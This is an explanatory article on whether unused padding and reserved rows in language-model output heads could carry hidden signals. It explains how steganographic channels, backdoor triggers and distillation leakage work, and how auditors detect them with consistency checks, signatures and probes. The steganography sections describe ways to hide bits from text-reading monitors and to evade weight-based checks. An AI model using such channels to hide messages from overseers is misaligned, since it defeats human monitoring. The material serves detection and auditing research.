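# Unused output-head capacity in language models as a channel for hidden signals

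## What are unused outputs, and why do language models have them?

A large language model is a program that continues text one small piece at a time. Before choosing each piece, it computes a score for every entry in a fixed vocabulary. Most vocabularies contain entries that never appear in ordinary text, some because they are reserved for later use and others because they correspond to no text. The model scores these entries too. An unused output is a score that the model computes but that is never sampled, shown or evaluated in ordinary use. Hardly anyone looks at these scores, so they might be able to carry hidden signals, either between two people who share a model or between two models when one trains the other.

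### From text to a sampled token

A tokenizer, a separate program with its own fixed table, splits text into tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks, single bytes) and replaces each with its number in the table, called the token id. The model looks up a vector for each id in its input embedding matrix and passes the vectors through its layers. Just before scoring the next token, the model has computed a vector of $d$ numbers for the current position, called the hidden state, $h$. In Qwen3.5-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen team, $d$ is 4,096.

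The scoring itself is one matrix multiplication. The output head has a row of $d$ numbers for each vocabulary entry, and the raw score of entry $i$, its logit, is the dot product of its output row with the hidden state:

$$z_i = w_i \cdot h$$

A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The software then draws the next token at random with these probabilities, or simply takes the likeliest.

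Suppose that $d$ is 2, the text so far is "The cat sat on the", and the hidden state is $(2, 1)$. The output head has one row for each of the three words in the vocabulary and a fourth row that corresponds to no text.

| Entry | Output row | Logit | $e^{\text{logit}}$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | (1, 1) | 3 | 20.1 | 0.68 |
| sofa | (1, 0) | 2 | 7.4 | 0.25 |
| moon | (−1, 2) | 0 | 1.0 | 0.03 |
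| (no text) | (0.01, −0.02) | 0 | 1.0 | 0.03 |

The fourth row is almost empty, yet it gets as much probability as "moon". An entry's probability is negligible only when its logit is well below the others, so a logit of zero doesn't guarantee a low probability. Software can also drop the row before the softmax, which raises the probability of "mat" from 0.68 to 0.71. An output that nobody sees can therefore change the probabilities of the other outputs unless software removes it first.

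### Where the unused entries come from

Developers add **padding rows** because graphics processors multiply matrices in blocks and lose speed when a matrix does not divide evenly into them. On Hugging Face, where most developers of open-weight (downloadable) models publish them, the user yinanxu asked why an early Qwen model had 151,936 embedding rows for 151,851 tokens. A maintainer replied that the team rounds up to a multiple of 128 for efficiency and that the model does not use the extra rows. Another user, Mikasaka, noted in *Why 72B model has different vocab size comparing with other models?* that the 72-billion-parameter version had 128 more rows than the smaller versions. The reply was that the vocabularies were the same, but larger models trained across many devices need padding.

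Tan and Wang (2024), in *1.5-Pints Technical Report*, cite a throughput loss of up to 25% when the vocabulary size is not divisible by 64. They started with a tokenizer of 32,000 entries, which is divisible by 64, and wanted to add a pad token. A pad token is a named filler that brings the sequences in a batch to equal length, and is unrelated to padding rows. Adding only that token would have made the size indivisible by 64, so they went up to the next multiple, 32,064. They used 15 of the 64 new entries for the pad token and chat-format markers, and gave the other 49 placeholder names but no function.

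Those 49 are **reserved tokens**. A developer who later needs a new marker, say for the start of a tool call, can use a reserved token without resizing any matrix. For example, fs90's *Gemma 3 tokenizer vocabulary, as reviewable text (.spm)* reports that Google reassigned 6,206 marker ids between Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, turning placeholders into named markers. Many other reserved tokens are never used. Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Even Small Reasoners Should Quote Their Sources*, argue that reserving tokens wastes vocabulary and leaves many untrained tokens that add to the risk of prompt injection (smuggling instructions into a model's input). They instead took the last 19 entries of their existing tokenizer, which were among the least trained, and retrained them as markers. Their model lost the ability to write "catching" as a single token, and the old meanings were essentially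 gone within a handful of training steps.

A placeholder name or a place on the special-token list is poor evidence that a row is untrained. Qwen trained the chat markers even in the Qwen3.5 base model, so that people can fine-tune it without updating the embeddings. Land and Bartolo (2024) surveyed the vocabularies of a wide range of open-weight models in *Fishing for Magikarp*. They often found that tokens they expected to be completely untrained had apparently appeared in training, probably because code repositories and guides to language models mention them in plain text.

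The number of leftover rows in a model is its configured vocabulary size minus the number of ids in its tokenizer. Qwen's configuration file for Qwen3.5-9B gives a vocabulary size of 248,320, which the model card marks as "padded". The highest id is 248,076 in the copy of the tokenizer file that the user T5Forst posted under the title *Qwen3.5-9B*. Ids start at zero, so there are 248,077 of them, which leaves 243 rows. frreiss did the same subtraction for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in *Tokenizer vocab size doesn't match model vocab size*. The figures for Kimi-K3 come from a bug report on the page of Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*.

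| Model | Rows in the output head | Entries in the tokenizer | Rows left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 248,320 | 248,077 | 243 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 201,088 | 200,019 | 1,069 |
| Kimi-K3 | 163,840 | 163,840 | 0 |

All three row counts are multiples of 128. Kimi-K3 needs no padding to reach one, because its vocabulary ends in a block of 256 places for special tokens, some of them in active use. frreiss described gpt-oss's 1,069 extra rows as missing reserved tokens, and when another user converted OpenAI's original tokenizer to the Hugging Face format, the result included names for them, plus one entry too many. The same row can therefore look like padding with one tokenizer file and like a reserved token with another. frreiss also warned that the model can emit these ids, and that software restricting output to the 200,019 listed tokens will then fail. The row counts show that spare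 rows exist, but they are not evidence that anyone has put them to a hidden use.

**Under-trained tokens** get into a vocabulary by accident. Developers usually build the tokenizer first, on a separate, smaller dataset, by merging neighbouring pieces of text that often occur together. A string that was common in that dataset can be nearly absent from the text that later trains the model. Merging also leaves intermediate fragments in the vocabulary. GPT-2's tokenizer has an entry for the username "TheNitromeFan" and another for "TheNitrome", which hardly ever occurs without the rest. Land and Bartolo report that under-trained tokens usually make up 0.1 to 1% of the vocabulary. In each model, they tested the 2% of tokens that looked most suspicious and counted those the model was very unlikely to produce even when the prompt clearly called for them. GPT-2 Medium had 49 of these out of 999 candidates.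 GPT-J, which uses GPT-2's tokenizer but was trained on different text, had 200 out of 999. GPT-NeoX, whose tokenizer and weights were trained on the same dataset, had 10 out of 993. These differences suggest that the mismatch between the two datasets causes much of the under-training.

**Outputs that a training loss ignores** are different because nothing in the vocabulary marks them. The loss is the number that training minimizes, and whoever writes the training code decides which outputs count toward it. A researcher can leave out an ordinary word, called a masked token, or add extra outputs that have no task, called auxiliary logits. A masked token is unused only in that training run, and the model may well produce it in normal use. Experiments with masked tokens or auxiliary logits are therefore evidence about real padding rows only by analogy.

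### What training does to a row that is never right

In ordinary training the model reads real text, and at each position the loss is $L = -\log p_y$, where $y$ is the token that actually comes next. Differentiating with respect to the logits gives $p_i - 1$ for the correct token and $p_i$ for every other. Since $z_i = w_i \cdot h$, the gradient on the output row of a token that is not correct is its probability times the hidden state:

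$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = p_i\, h$$

A training step with step size $\eta$ moves the row against its gradient, to $w_i - \eta\, p_i\, h$. In the toy example, with $\eta = 0.1$, the textless row moves by $(-0.0068, -0.0034)$ and its logit for that hidden state drops from 0 to −0.017. This change is tiny, but a padding row or a reserved token is never the right answer, so at every position of every training text its row is moved away from the hidden state, never toward it.

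Over a whole training run, the row ends up at

$$w_i^{\text{final}} = w_i^{\text{start}} - \eta \sum_t p_{i,t}\, h_t$$

Hidden states differ from position to position, but they generally have an average that is not zero. In the sum, the differences largely cancel and the average piles up. Any two never-correct rows start with similar small probabilities and so receive nearly the same pushes, which means that they drift together, away from the average hidden state. Land and Bartolo rely on this shared direction to find under-trained tokens. They suggest that the rest of the network may adapt to it as well: if the hidden state always contains a constant component opposite to that direction, every never-correct token reliably gets a very negative logit. The drift slows itself down, because the push is proportional to $p_i$ and $p_i$ shrinks as the logit falls. (Optimisers in common use, such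 as AdamW, rescale each gradient by its recent size. That changes the steps, but it changes them in much the same way for all the rows in question.)

All of this assumes that the padding rows take part in the softmax. If the training software cuts them off before it computes the loss, their gradient is zero and they keep their random starting values. Qwen3.5-9B's configuration gives an "initializer_range" of 0.02, which Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* defines as the standard deviation of the starting values in all weight matrices. A row of 4,096 such values has a length of about $0.02 \times \sqrt{4096} = 1.28$, and two such rows are almost perpendicular. Healthy padding rows can therefore be tightly clustered or look like random noise, depending on whether the training code includes them in the softmax, which the configuration file does not record.

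Weight decay complicates both cases. This common addition to training multiplies every weight by a number slightly below one at each step, here $1 - \eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the decay. A row that gets no gradient keeps its direction and shrinks. Tan and Wang trained with $\lambda = 0.1$ and a step size that fell from 0.0004 to 0.00004. Over the roughly 54,000 steps that their batch size implies, decay alone would shrink an untouched row to about 30% of its starting length, provided that it applied to the output head. A row that does get the gradient settles where the gradient and the decay balance, at about $-\frac{1}{\lambda}$ times the average of $p_i h$. If decay pulls the row closer to zero than that, its logit and probability rise, which strengthens the gradient and pushes the row back.

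The effect of training on an unused token also depends on whether the model has one vocabulary matrix or two. An untied head has its own matrix, separate from the input embeddings. In that case, as Land and Bartolo explain, a token that never appears in the training text gets no gradient on its input embedding, which stays at its small starting value or decays towards zero, while its output row is pushed away at every step. A tied head uses a single matrix for both jobs, so the push on the output row also changes the input embedding, even for a reserved token that has never occurred in any text. The Qwen3.5 family includes both designs. Qwen3.5-9B has an untied head, and the smaller Qwen3.5-4B has a tied one, according to the copy of its model card in FriendliAI's *Qwen3.5 Highlights*.

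### When spare capacity becomes a channel

A hidden channel needs more than unused capacity. It also needs a sender, which is a person or process that shapes some part of a model or its outputs, and a receiver, whose knowledge or behaviour changes as a result. The carrier is the part between them whose removal stops the transfer. A monitor watches for such transfers but does not look at the carrier. The transfer can be unintentional, as when one model's quirks leak into another through a set of numbers that the engineers forgot about. Deliberately hiding a message so that its existence goes unnoticed is called steganography.

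Unused outputs could carry hidden signals because a monitor usually reads the generated text. The 243 padding rows of Qwen3.5-9B hold just under a million weights and produce 243 extra logits at every position. If the software drops those logits before sampling, changing them cannot affect the text. But they are computed from the same 4,096 numbers as the visible logits, which limits how much they can add, and a receiver needs a way to access them.

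Distillation trains a student model to reproduce the outputs of a teacher model, often the teacher's full set of probabilities and not only the token it chose. If the teacher gives token $i$ the probability $q_i$, the gradient on the student's output row for that token becomes $(p_i - q_i)\,h$. The target for a never-correct token is therefore $q_i$ instead of the zero used in ordinary training, so the student is also trained to match the teacher's unused outputs unless the software leaves them out. This matters because of subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a trait of its teacher from training data that does not mention or show the trait.

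A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants in a model and that appears only when a particular trigger is present. In the terms above, the person who plants it is the sender, and the monitor is a tester who never happens to use the trigger. A reserved token is an obvious candidate for a trigger because it rarely appears in normal text. A padding row is a less likely candidate because no string of text should lead to it. However, the Kimi-K3 bug report describes a case in which plain text produced ids outside the range in the model's own configuration. Seven markers left over from the previous generation's tokenizer had ids just past the last row of the matrix, and one of the two standard ways of encoding text produced those ids whenever a user typed the markers. The chat format was not affected, and the reporter demonstrated only a crash, using a stand-in matrix of the declared size.

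## How much could unused outputs carry, and who could read it?

In normal operation, the 243 padding logits of Qwen3.5-9B add no information to the other 248,077 logits, because those are more than enough to recover the whole hidden state. Any advantage a sender could gain from padding outputs therefore depends mostly on who can see them.

### Extra rows read the same hidden state

Stack the ordinary output rows into a matrix $W_o$ and the unused ones into a matrix $W_u$. The ordinary logits are $z_o = W_o h$ and the unused ones are $z_u = W_u h$. For Qwen3.5-9B the first formula amounts to 248,077 equations in 4,096 unknowns. As long as 4,096 of the ordinary rows are linearly independent (no row among them is a weighted sum of the others), the equations have exactly one solution:

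$$h = (W_o^\top W_o)^{-1} W_o^\top z_o$$

Putting this into the second formula gives

$$z_u = W_u (W_o^\top W_o)^{-1} W_o^\top z_o$$

So every unused logit is a weighted sum of the ordinary logits, and the weights in that sum are the same for every prompt.

The toy model from the previous section shows this with small numbers. The row for "sofa" is $(1, 0)$, so its logit is simply the first number in the hidden state. The row for "mat" is $(1, 1)$, so subtracting the "sofa" logit from the "mat" logit leaves the second number. The textless row is $(0.01, -0.02)$, and its logit is therefore

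$$z_u = 0.01\,z_{\text{sofa}} - 0.02\,(z_{\text{mat}} - z_{\text{sofa}}) = 0.03\,z_{\text{sofa}} - 0.02\,z_{\text{mat}}$$

With the hidden state $(2, 1)$, "mat" scores 3 and "sofa" scores 2, so the formula gives $0.06 - 0.06 = 0$, as before. With the hidden state $(1, 3)$, they score 4 and 1, and the formula gives $-0.05$, the same result as multiplying the textless row by $(1, 3)$ directly. The logit of "moon" is equally redundant because it equals $2\,z_{\text{mat}} - 3\,z_{\text{sofa}}$.

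Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) presents it as a limit on what a model can express. The true log-probabilities of the next token form a matrix with one row per context. If the rank of that matrix (its number of independent rows) is greater than $d + 1$, no choice of weights lets the model match the true probabilities in every context. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) proves that a model with $d \geq 2$ can still pick out the most likely token and match its probability as closely as desired.

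The exact limit applies to one position at a time, and each new token brings a new hidden state. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, studied longer stretches of text. They built matrices of logits from models such as OLMo-7b, with a row for each of up to 10,000 prompts and columns for possible continuations. Low-rank matrices approximated these well. The output head does not force this pattern, which emerges early in training. But the approximation error shrinks only gradually as the rank increases, so an auditor cannot use the pattern as an exact test.

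The algebra also assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. Rounding could erase the small effect that a direction in the hidden state has on the ordinary outputs, while an unused row amplifies that same direction. The next section discusses this possibility.

### Checking logits against the weights

The same redundancy gives an auditor who has the weights a consistency check. Suppose a server has recorded all the logits at some position. The auditor finds the hidden state $\hat h$ that best fits the ordinary logits, predicts each unused logit from it, and looks at the difference:

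$$r_u = z_u - w_u \cdot \hat h$$

If nobody has changed the logits, $r_u$ is zero apart from rounding. In the toy model, suppose the recorded logits are 3, 2 and 0 for the three words and 0.5 for the textless row. The words' logits give $\hat h = (2, 1)$, so the textless row's logit should be 0, and something must have changed it after the matrix multiplication.

Many records hold log-probabilities instead of logits. Each log-probability is the logit minus a constant that is the same for all entries, so the auditor can cancel the constant by subtracting one entry from the others. This uses up one entry, so recovering the hidden state takes $d + 1$ entries instead of $d$, which in the toy model means all three words.

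In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, neighbouring values between 8 and 16 are 1/16 apart. An auditor has to accept rounding discrepancies of about that size, so a sender could hide a signal by making only very small changes.

The check cannot detect a row that someone planted in the weights. Suppose an attacker replaces the textless row with $(3, -5)$ before publishing the model. For the hidden state $(2, 1)$, the row's logit is now 1. An auditor who downloads the same file also computes 1, so the difference is zero. An auditor with a clean earlier copy of the weights could find the change by comparing the two files, without using the check.

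A sender could also alter the hidden state itself and recompute every logit from it. The resulting logits are consistent, but the ordinary ones change too, so the text may change. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) describes a further constraint that limits such alterations. Almost all current models rescale the hidden state to a fixed length before the output head, apart from learned adjustments that an auditor can undo. Fixed-length vectors lie on a sphere, and the output head stretches the sphere into a high-dimensional ellipse. In the toy model, changing the hidden state from $(2, 1)$ to $(2, 2)$ gives consistent logits of 4, 2, 2 and −0.02, but the hidden state's squared length rises from 5 to 8, so the logits are no longer on the ellipse.

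Finlayson and colleagues tested the idea on outputs from Olmo 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and gpt-oss. They first projected each output into the linear subspace of the other models, so that a linear check would pass. The outputs were still several orders of magnitude closer to the ellipse of the model that had produced them than to those of the other models. The method also distinguished the final version of Olmo 2 from the checkpoint just before it. These experiments compared whole models, so the method's ability to detect tampered padding logits is inferred from the geometry.

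### Invisible in text, readable in the logits

If the likeliest token's logit is higher than an unused logit by a gap $g$, the unused output has the probability

$$p_u = p_{\text{top}}\, e^{-g}$$

The table uses example gaps rather than measured ones. It assumes that the most likely token has a probability close to one and that all 243 padding outputs of Qwen3.5-9B have the same gap.

| Gap | Probability of one padding output | Probability of any of the 243 | Average number of tokens until one appears |
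|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻² | about 90 |
| 20 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 million |
| 30 | 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 44 billion |

Padding outputs would show up on every page of text at a gap of 10 unless the software removed them, but no reader would ever encounter one at a gap of 30. Many samplers also discard all but the few most likely tokens before drawing, which makes the probability of a padding output exactly zero.

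Suppose someone raises one of these logits by 1, so that its gap shrinks from 30 to 29. The token's probability rises by about 1.6 × 10⁻¹³. The 32-bit floating-point numbers just below one are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so the computed probability of the most likely token doesn't change. The change is obvious in the raw logits, where −10 has become −9.

A server could send 243 bits with every token, without changing the text, by setting each of the 243 logits to one of two levels. But it would fail the consistency check, because 243 arbitrary choices will not match the hidden state that the ordinary logits imply. A planted row passes the check, but the server can't set its logit freely, because that logit is always the same function of the hidden state.

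### Who could read them?

Someone who has the weights and the prompt can rerun the model and read the hidden state directly. At most, a planted row could give this reader some property of the prompt as a single number, which would save them from training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's internal numbers or outputs.

A probe can recover a lot even from ordinary logits. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, showed three models pictures of simple objects and asked for one-word answers to questions such as whether there was a blue sphere. They trained linear probes on the logits for that word. With Qwen3-VL-8B, a probe given only the top two logits ("Yes" and "No") identified the object's colour 14% of the time, against 12% by chance. With as many top logits as the model has layers, roughly 30 to 40, accuracy rose to 84%,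 almost the same as with the full hidden state. Some questions named the colour, but the probes also recovered properties that the question didn't mention, though somewhat less accurately. None of the models had a planted row or special training to leak this information.

An API customer usually sees much less. According to Fedzechkina and colleagues, Google Gemini and several OpenAI models return the 20 most likely tokens, while vLLM, a popular program for serving open-weight models, can return any number. When the researchers gave their probes only the top 20 logits of each response, colour accuracy fell to between 37% and 48%. A padding output with a gap of 30 will not appear in the top 20. A customer could read it directly from a vLLM server that returns every output, unless the server removes the padding first. An interface that gave the full ranking of tokens without their scores would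 show where each unused output ranks, but not the size of its gap.

A program that handles the model's output could read a different kind of signal. Suppose a model emits a reserved token, and the chat program keeps it in the context but strips special tokens from the displayed text. The user sees a normal sentence, while the model's later output can depend on the extra token. A choice among 243 such tokens would carry $\log_2 243 \approx 7.9$ bits. This works only if the token is sampled, so its logit has to be high, unlike the low logits in the table. The token is then hidden from users rather than never sampled. It would appear in a log of token ids but not in a log of the displayed text.

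There appears to be no documented case of a model signalling through stripped special tokens or padding rows. The nearest documented cases also rely on software storing something it does not display, but they use invisible Unicode characters, which are part of the ordinary text. *STEGOGUARD-LM* (2026), an evaluation of defences against hidden channels, includes an example in which a program inserts such characters before the final full stop of a response. The characters encode eight bits without changing the displayed text, and deleting them removes the message. In 2024, Johann Rehberger showed that invisible characters could carry personal data out of Microsoft's Copilot (described in Meier, Wahle and colleagues, *TrojanStego*, 2025).

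A human who sees only the displayed text can't see a signal carried by unused logits, so a sender has to change the text to reach that reader.

### What outputs already reveal about the model

Outsiders have used the rank limit to learn about the output head. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) collected the outputs for many random prompts and counted how many were independent. Without rounding, the count would stop rising at $d$. With rounding, it keeps rising, so they looked for a sharp drop in the singular values, which measure how much the outputs vary in each independent direction. They recovered the entire output heads of OpenAI's ada and babbage models for under $20 in queries, and estimated that recovering gpt-3.5-turbo's would cost under $2,000.

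They could recover each head only up to an unknown $d \times d$ transformation. This transformation hides the rows' lengths and the angles between them, but a row that is a copy or a weighted sum of others remains so. An auditor without the weights could therefore spot a padding row that duplicates an ordinary one, provided that the API gave access to the padding outputs.

*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) developed a similar method at the same time and estimated gpt-3.5-turbo's $d$ at about 4,096. It also showed that after collecting $d$ independent full outputs, one can reconstruct any later output from $d$ of its values. For a model of that size, this cuts the number of API calls per full output from about 20,000 to 800. A customer who had once collected full outputs that included the padding logits could then calculate those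 logits for new prompts from the logits of ordinary tokens alone.

Both methods relied on an option that let customers bring chosen tokens into the visible list by adding a bias to them. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response to Carlini and colleagues.

Later work uses the same geometry as a signature that identifies which model produced an output. A linear signature is easy to forge, because anyone who has collected enough outputs can produce new ones that satisfy the same linear constraints. An ellipse signature is much harder to forge. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that the necessary queries would cost about $1,000 for OpenAI's small babbage-002 model, over $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and over $16 million for a 70-billion-parameter model with prices like GPT-4 Turbo's. By a rough extrapolation, fitting the ellipse to those outputs would then take thousands of years for a model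 the size of the largest of these. These obstacles protect only against outsiders, because whoever runs the server has the weights and can compute points on the ellipse at will.

The newest signature, described in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026), uses token rankings and needs no probabilities. It works because an output head can produce only a small share of all possible token orderings. A random head with seven tokens and $d = 3$ can produce 352 of the 5,040 orderings, and the share shrinks rapidly as the matrix grows. The researchers took 100 full rankings from Pythia 70M, a small open model, then changed the model by a single training step that moved no weight by more than 0.000122. The changed model could not produce any of the 100 rankings. They also proved that constructing a head to fit a given set of rankings is NP-hard,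 so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

Full rankings leak an approximate copy of the output head, but the copy is far too coarse to forge the signature. Publishing only the top-ranked tokens avoids this leak. For Pythia 70M, lists of about 370 to 16,000 tokens identified the model without revealing a close copy of its head.

Even such a sensitive signature would not reveal a planted padding row if the ranking is shortened. The ordinary rows are unchanged, so the original head can produce the same order at the top, and the padding row stays below the cut in both heads. To detect the planted row this way, the auditor would need rankings that include the padding outputs.

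### Hiding bits in ordinary words

When the receiver sees only text, a sender can hide a secret in the choice of words, because most sentences can continue in several reasonable ways. Meier and colleagues fine-tuned two eight-billion-parameter models, Llama and Ministral, to do this with a four-letter (32-bit) secret in the prompt. They split the vocabulary into odd and even token ids, ignoring special tokens, and trained the models to pick each token from the half that matches the next bit of the secret.

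Llama's output gave back all 32 bits of a new secret 87% of the time when the prompt had appeared in training, although the abstract gives this figure as accuracy on held-out prompts. With new prompts it fell to 56%, but 97% of the individual bits were still right. The abstract's other figure, over 97% with majority voting across three outputs, comes from Ministral, which reached 78% with a single output.

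The channel has drawbacks that a low padding logit would not have. The fully fine-tuned Llama's score on a test of following precise instructions fell by up to 19%, and Ministral's fell by up to 55%. Human annotators who knew that some outputs might be compromised classified 79% of Llama's correctly when shown one at a time, and 91% when shown a clean and a compromised output side by side. They noticed misspellings and odd capitals, which occur when the natural next token is in the wrong half. Further fine-tuning on about 1,500 harmless examples cut the share of correct bits from 96% to 65%, and 7,000 examples reduced it to chance.

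Anyone who suspects odd and even ids can decode the message. In *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (first released in January 2026), Westphal, Navaie and Rosas made this harder by dividing the tokens by their position in the model's embedding space, with a secret key that sets the boundary. They also recovered more secrets in full than with odd and even ids in the same set-up, using LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices. The rate rose from 17% to 30% for Llama 8B and from 24% to 43% for Ministral 8B. In separate training on a different set of prompts, it rose from 9% to 19% for Llama 70B.

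Westphal and colleagues argue that output statistics will not reveal such a channel, because any fine-tuning shifts a model's probabilities. In one calculation, hiding ten bits per token requires a shift of only about 0.026 nats, much less than fine-tuning normally causes. But ten bits per token means dividing the vocabulary into 1,024 groups, and the calculation optimistically assumes that the best token in the required group is always the second most likely overall, with a probability of 0.3. For most groups, the best token would be far less likely, and forcing it would require a much larger shift. The channel that Westphal and colleagues trained carried one bit per token.

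Their detection method uses linear probes on the model's final layer. The probes predicted 95 to 100% of the hidden bits in most of the fine-tuned models, against about 60% in the base models. The gap did not appear for the variant that used embeddings both to encode the letters and to divide the vocabulary, and full fine-tuning of Ministral gave less clear results. A separate probe, designed to recover the secret itself without information about how the bits were encoded, also did better on the compromised models. When the researchers mixed ordinary instruction data into the training, the bit probes still reached at least 96% in 15 of 16 configurations. To use this method, an auditor needs access to the hidden states. The probes must also be trained on prompts with known secrets, so the auditor has to guess roughly what kind of secret the model leaks.

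A sender may not need to change the model. Sampling software generates its random numbers from a starting number called the seed, and *Steganography Without Modification* (Mächtle, Sander and colleagues, 2026) uses that seed as the message. The receiver tries all $2^{32}$ seeds and keeps the one that would have produced the text. With a shared prompt, recovery was up to 100% accurate within 300 tokens and took under 35 seconds on one graphics processor. Without the prompt, recovery needed 600 to 800 tokens. The method leaves the model's weights and probabilities unchanged, so an auditor can't detect it by inspecting them.

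Mächtle and colleagues also had to deal with a problem that affects anyone who decodes token ids from text, which is that different token sequences can produce the same text. For example, a model might write "Hell" and then "o", and a tokenizer will read the result as the single token "Hello". Their receiver tries the alternative sequences when it has the prompt. This doesn't help if a program has stripped a special token, because the text contains nothing to reconstruct it from.

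| Carrier | Who sends | What the receiver needs | What researchers have shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even token ids (Meier and colleagues) | A fine-tuned model | Text and tokenizer | 32 bits in 32 tokens, 87% complete at best from one output |
| Keyed halves of the vocabulary (Westphal and colleagues) | A fine-tuned model | Text, tokenizer and key | 32 bits in 32 tokens, 78% complete at best |
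| Rank of each chosen token (*STEGOGUARD-LM*) | Whoever controls sampling | Text, prompt, key and the model's logits | 67 bits in 67 tokens, in one example |
| Sampling seed (Mächtle and colleagues) | Whoever sets the seed | Text and the same model | 32 bits in 300 tokens |
| Padding logits | Whoever alters the server or the weights | Raw logits | No known demonstration |

### When would a sender prefer unused outputs?

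If the receiver sees only text, ordinary words carry a hidden signal better than unused logits do. Unused logits are useful when the receiver gets the raw logits and the monitor reads only the text. Altering them does not lower the quality of the writing, and a server that did so could send hundreds of bits per token instead of one. But someone who controls the server and can export its raw logits could probably send the same data more easily by other means. Unused logits therefore offer an advantage only where full logits already leave the system for an accepted reason and nobody checks them against the weights.

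In distillation, the student trains on the teacher's full logits, including padding outputs unless the software drops them, so no one has to extract or decode a message.

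## Can a model keep information where its output head barely reads it?

Changes of the same size in the hidden state can have very different effects on the logits, depending on their direction. A model could therefore store information in directions that have little effect on its text, and an unused output row aligned with one of those directions could reveal it. Anyone with the weights can confirm that such directions exist. Several experiments show that models use them for ordinary computation, but no known experiment shows a model using them to conceal something.

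### Strong and weak directions

Singular value decomposition describes the output head $W$ as a set of $d$ perpendicular directions, each with its own strength:

$$W h = \sum_i \sigma_i \,(v_i \cdot h)\, a_i$$

Each $v_i$ is a unit vector in the space of hidden states. Moving a hidden state one unit along $v_i$ moves the logits a distance $\sigma_i$, the singular value, along the unit vector $a_i$.

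In a new toy head, the output rows for "mat", "sofa" and "moon" are $(2, 0.1)$, $(2, -0.1)$ and $(-4, 0)$. Its two singular directions are the first and second coordinate axes, with singular values of $\sqrt{24} \approx 4.9$ and $\sqrt{0.02} \approx 0.14$.

| Hidden state | Logits (mat, sofa, moon) | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2, 2, −4 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.00 |
| (2, 0), after a strong step | 4, 4, −8 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.00 |
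| (1, 1), after a weak step | 2.1, 1.9, −4 | 0.55, 0.45, 0.00 |

The strong step moves the logits about 35 times as far as the weak step, but only the weak step breaks the tie between "mat" and "sofa". A direction can therefore have little overall effect on the logits and still determine which of two likely words gets the higher logit.

Suppose the head also has a padding row of $(0, 5)$. The weak step raises its logit from 0 to 5. In exact arithmetic this logit is redundant, like every unused logit, but rounding can change that. If the weak entries are 0.01 instead of 0.1, moving the hidden state from $(5, 0)$ to $(5, 1)$ changes the "mat" logit from 10 to 10.01 and the "sofa" logit from 10 to 9.99, but bfloat16 stores all of these as 10. The padding logit still rises to 5, so it carries information that the ordinary logits have lost. Whether this happens in practice depends on how weak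 the weakest directions of real models are.

### What models use weak directions for

The idea that models might store information in these weak directions comes from *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024). A model keeps a running vector for each position, and every layer adds to it. After the last layer, a normalisation step rescales this vector to produce the hidden state. Cancedda suspected that models keep long-range information in the weak directions of the running vector, where it would not disturb the next-token prediction.

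Cancedda studied Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Cancedda sorted the directions of each output head by singular value, split them into 20 bands of 5%, and called the weakest band "dark", after dark matter. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the dark band contains 256 of 5,120 directions. Cancedda then filtered chosen bands out of the models' internal vectors and measured the average loss on 405 English prompts. At one early layer of the 13-billion-parameter model, the loss stayed high until the filter let the dark band back in. If that band held only noise, the loss should have recovered sooner.

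This was mostly due to the attention sink. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that copy information from earlier positions. Each head has to spread a fixed total of attention over those positions, even when it has nothing useful to copy, and models learn to send the surplus to the first token. What the heads copy from that token should interfere with the prediction as little as possible. In the 13-billion-parameter model, an early layer writes a very large, almost entirely dark vector at the first token, and the last few layers erase it.

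To test this explanation, Cancedda swapped the filtered parts between different prompts instead of deleting them. The first token is the same marker in every prompt, so the swap left it unchanged and scrambled the others. The sharp drop in loss at the dark band disappeared. When Cancedda filtered only the first token, the drop returned. With the dark band kept, removing another 25% of the directions after layer 12 raised the loss only from 2.47 to 2.74.

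Weak directions also help set a model's confidence. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studied neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small that have large output weights but almost no direct effect on the logits. These "entropy neurons" write almost exclusively to the weakest directions of the output head. The head has 768 singular values, which drop to nearly zero around the 755th.

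These neurons work through the final normalisation. Suppose this step rescales every vector to length one in the toy model above. The vector $(1, 0)$ gives "moon" a probability of 0.1%. If a neuron adds 3 in the weak direction, the vector becomes $(1, 3)$, which the normalisation shrinks to about $(0.32, 0.95)$. The strong coordinate has fallen to less than a third of its original value, and the probability of "moon" rises to 7%. The neuron has made the model less certain without favouring any word much.

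Stolfo and colleagues confirmed the mechanism by fixing each neuron at its average value, once with the normalisation free to respond and once with its scale held constant. Holding the scale constant removed much of the effect for six entropy neurons but made no significant difference for 100 random ones. The entropy neurons seem to make the model's predictions less confident. When the researchers repeated a passage of 100 tokens, the model became very confident the second time, and limiting one entropy neuron to its earlier average cut the remaining uncertainty by up to 70%.

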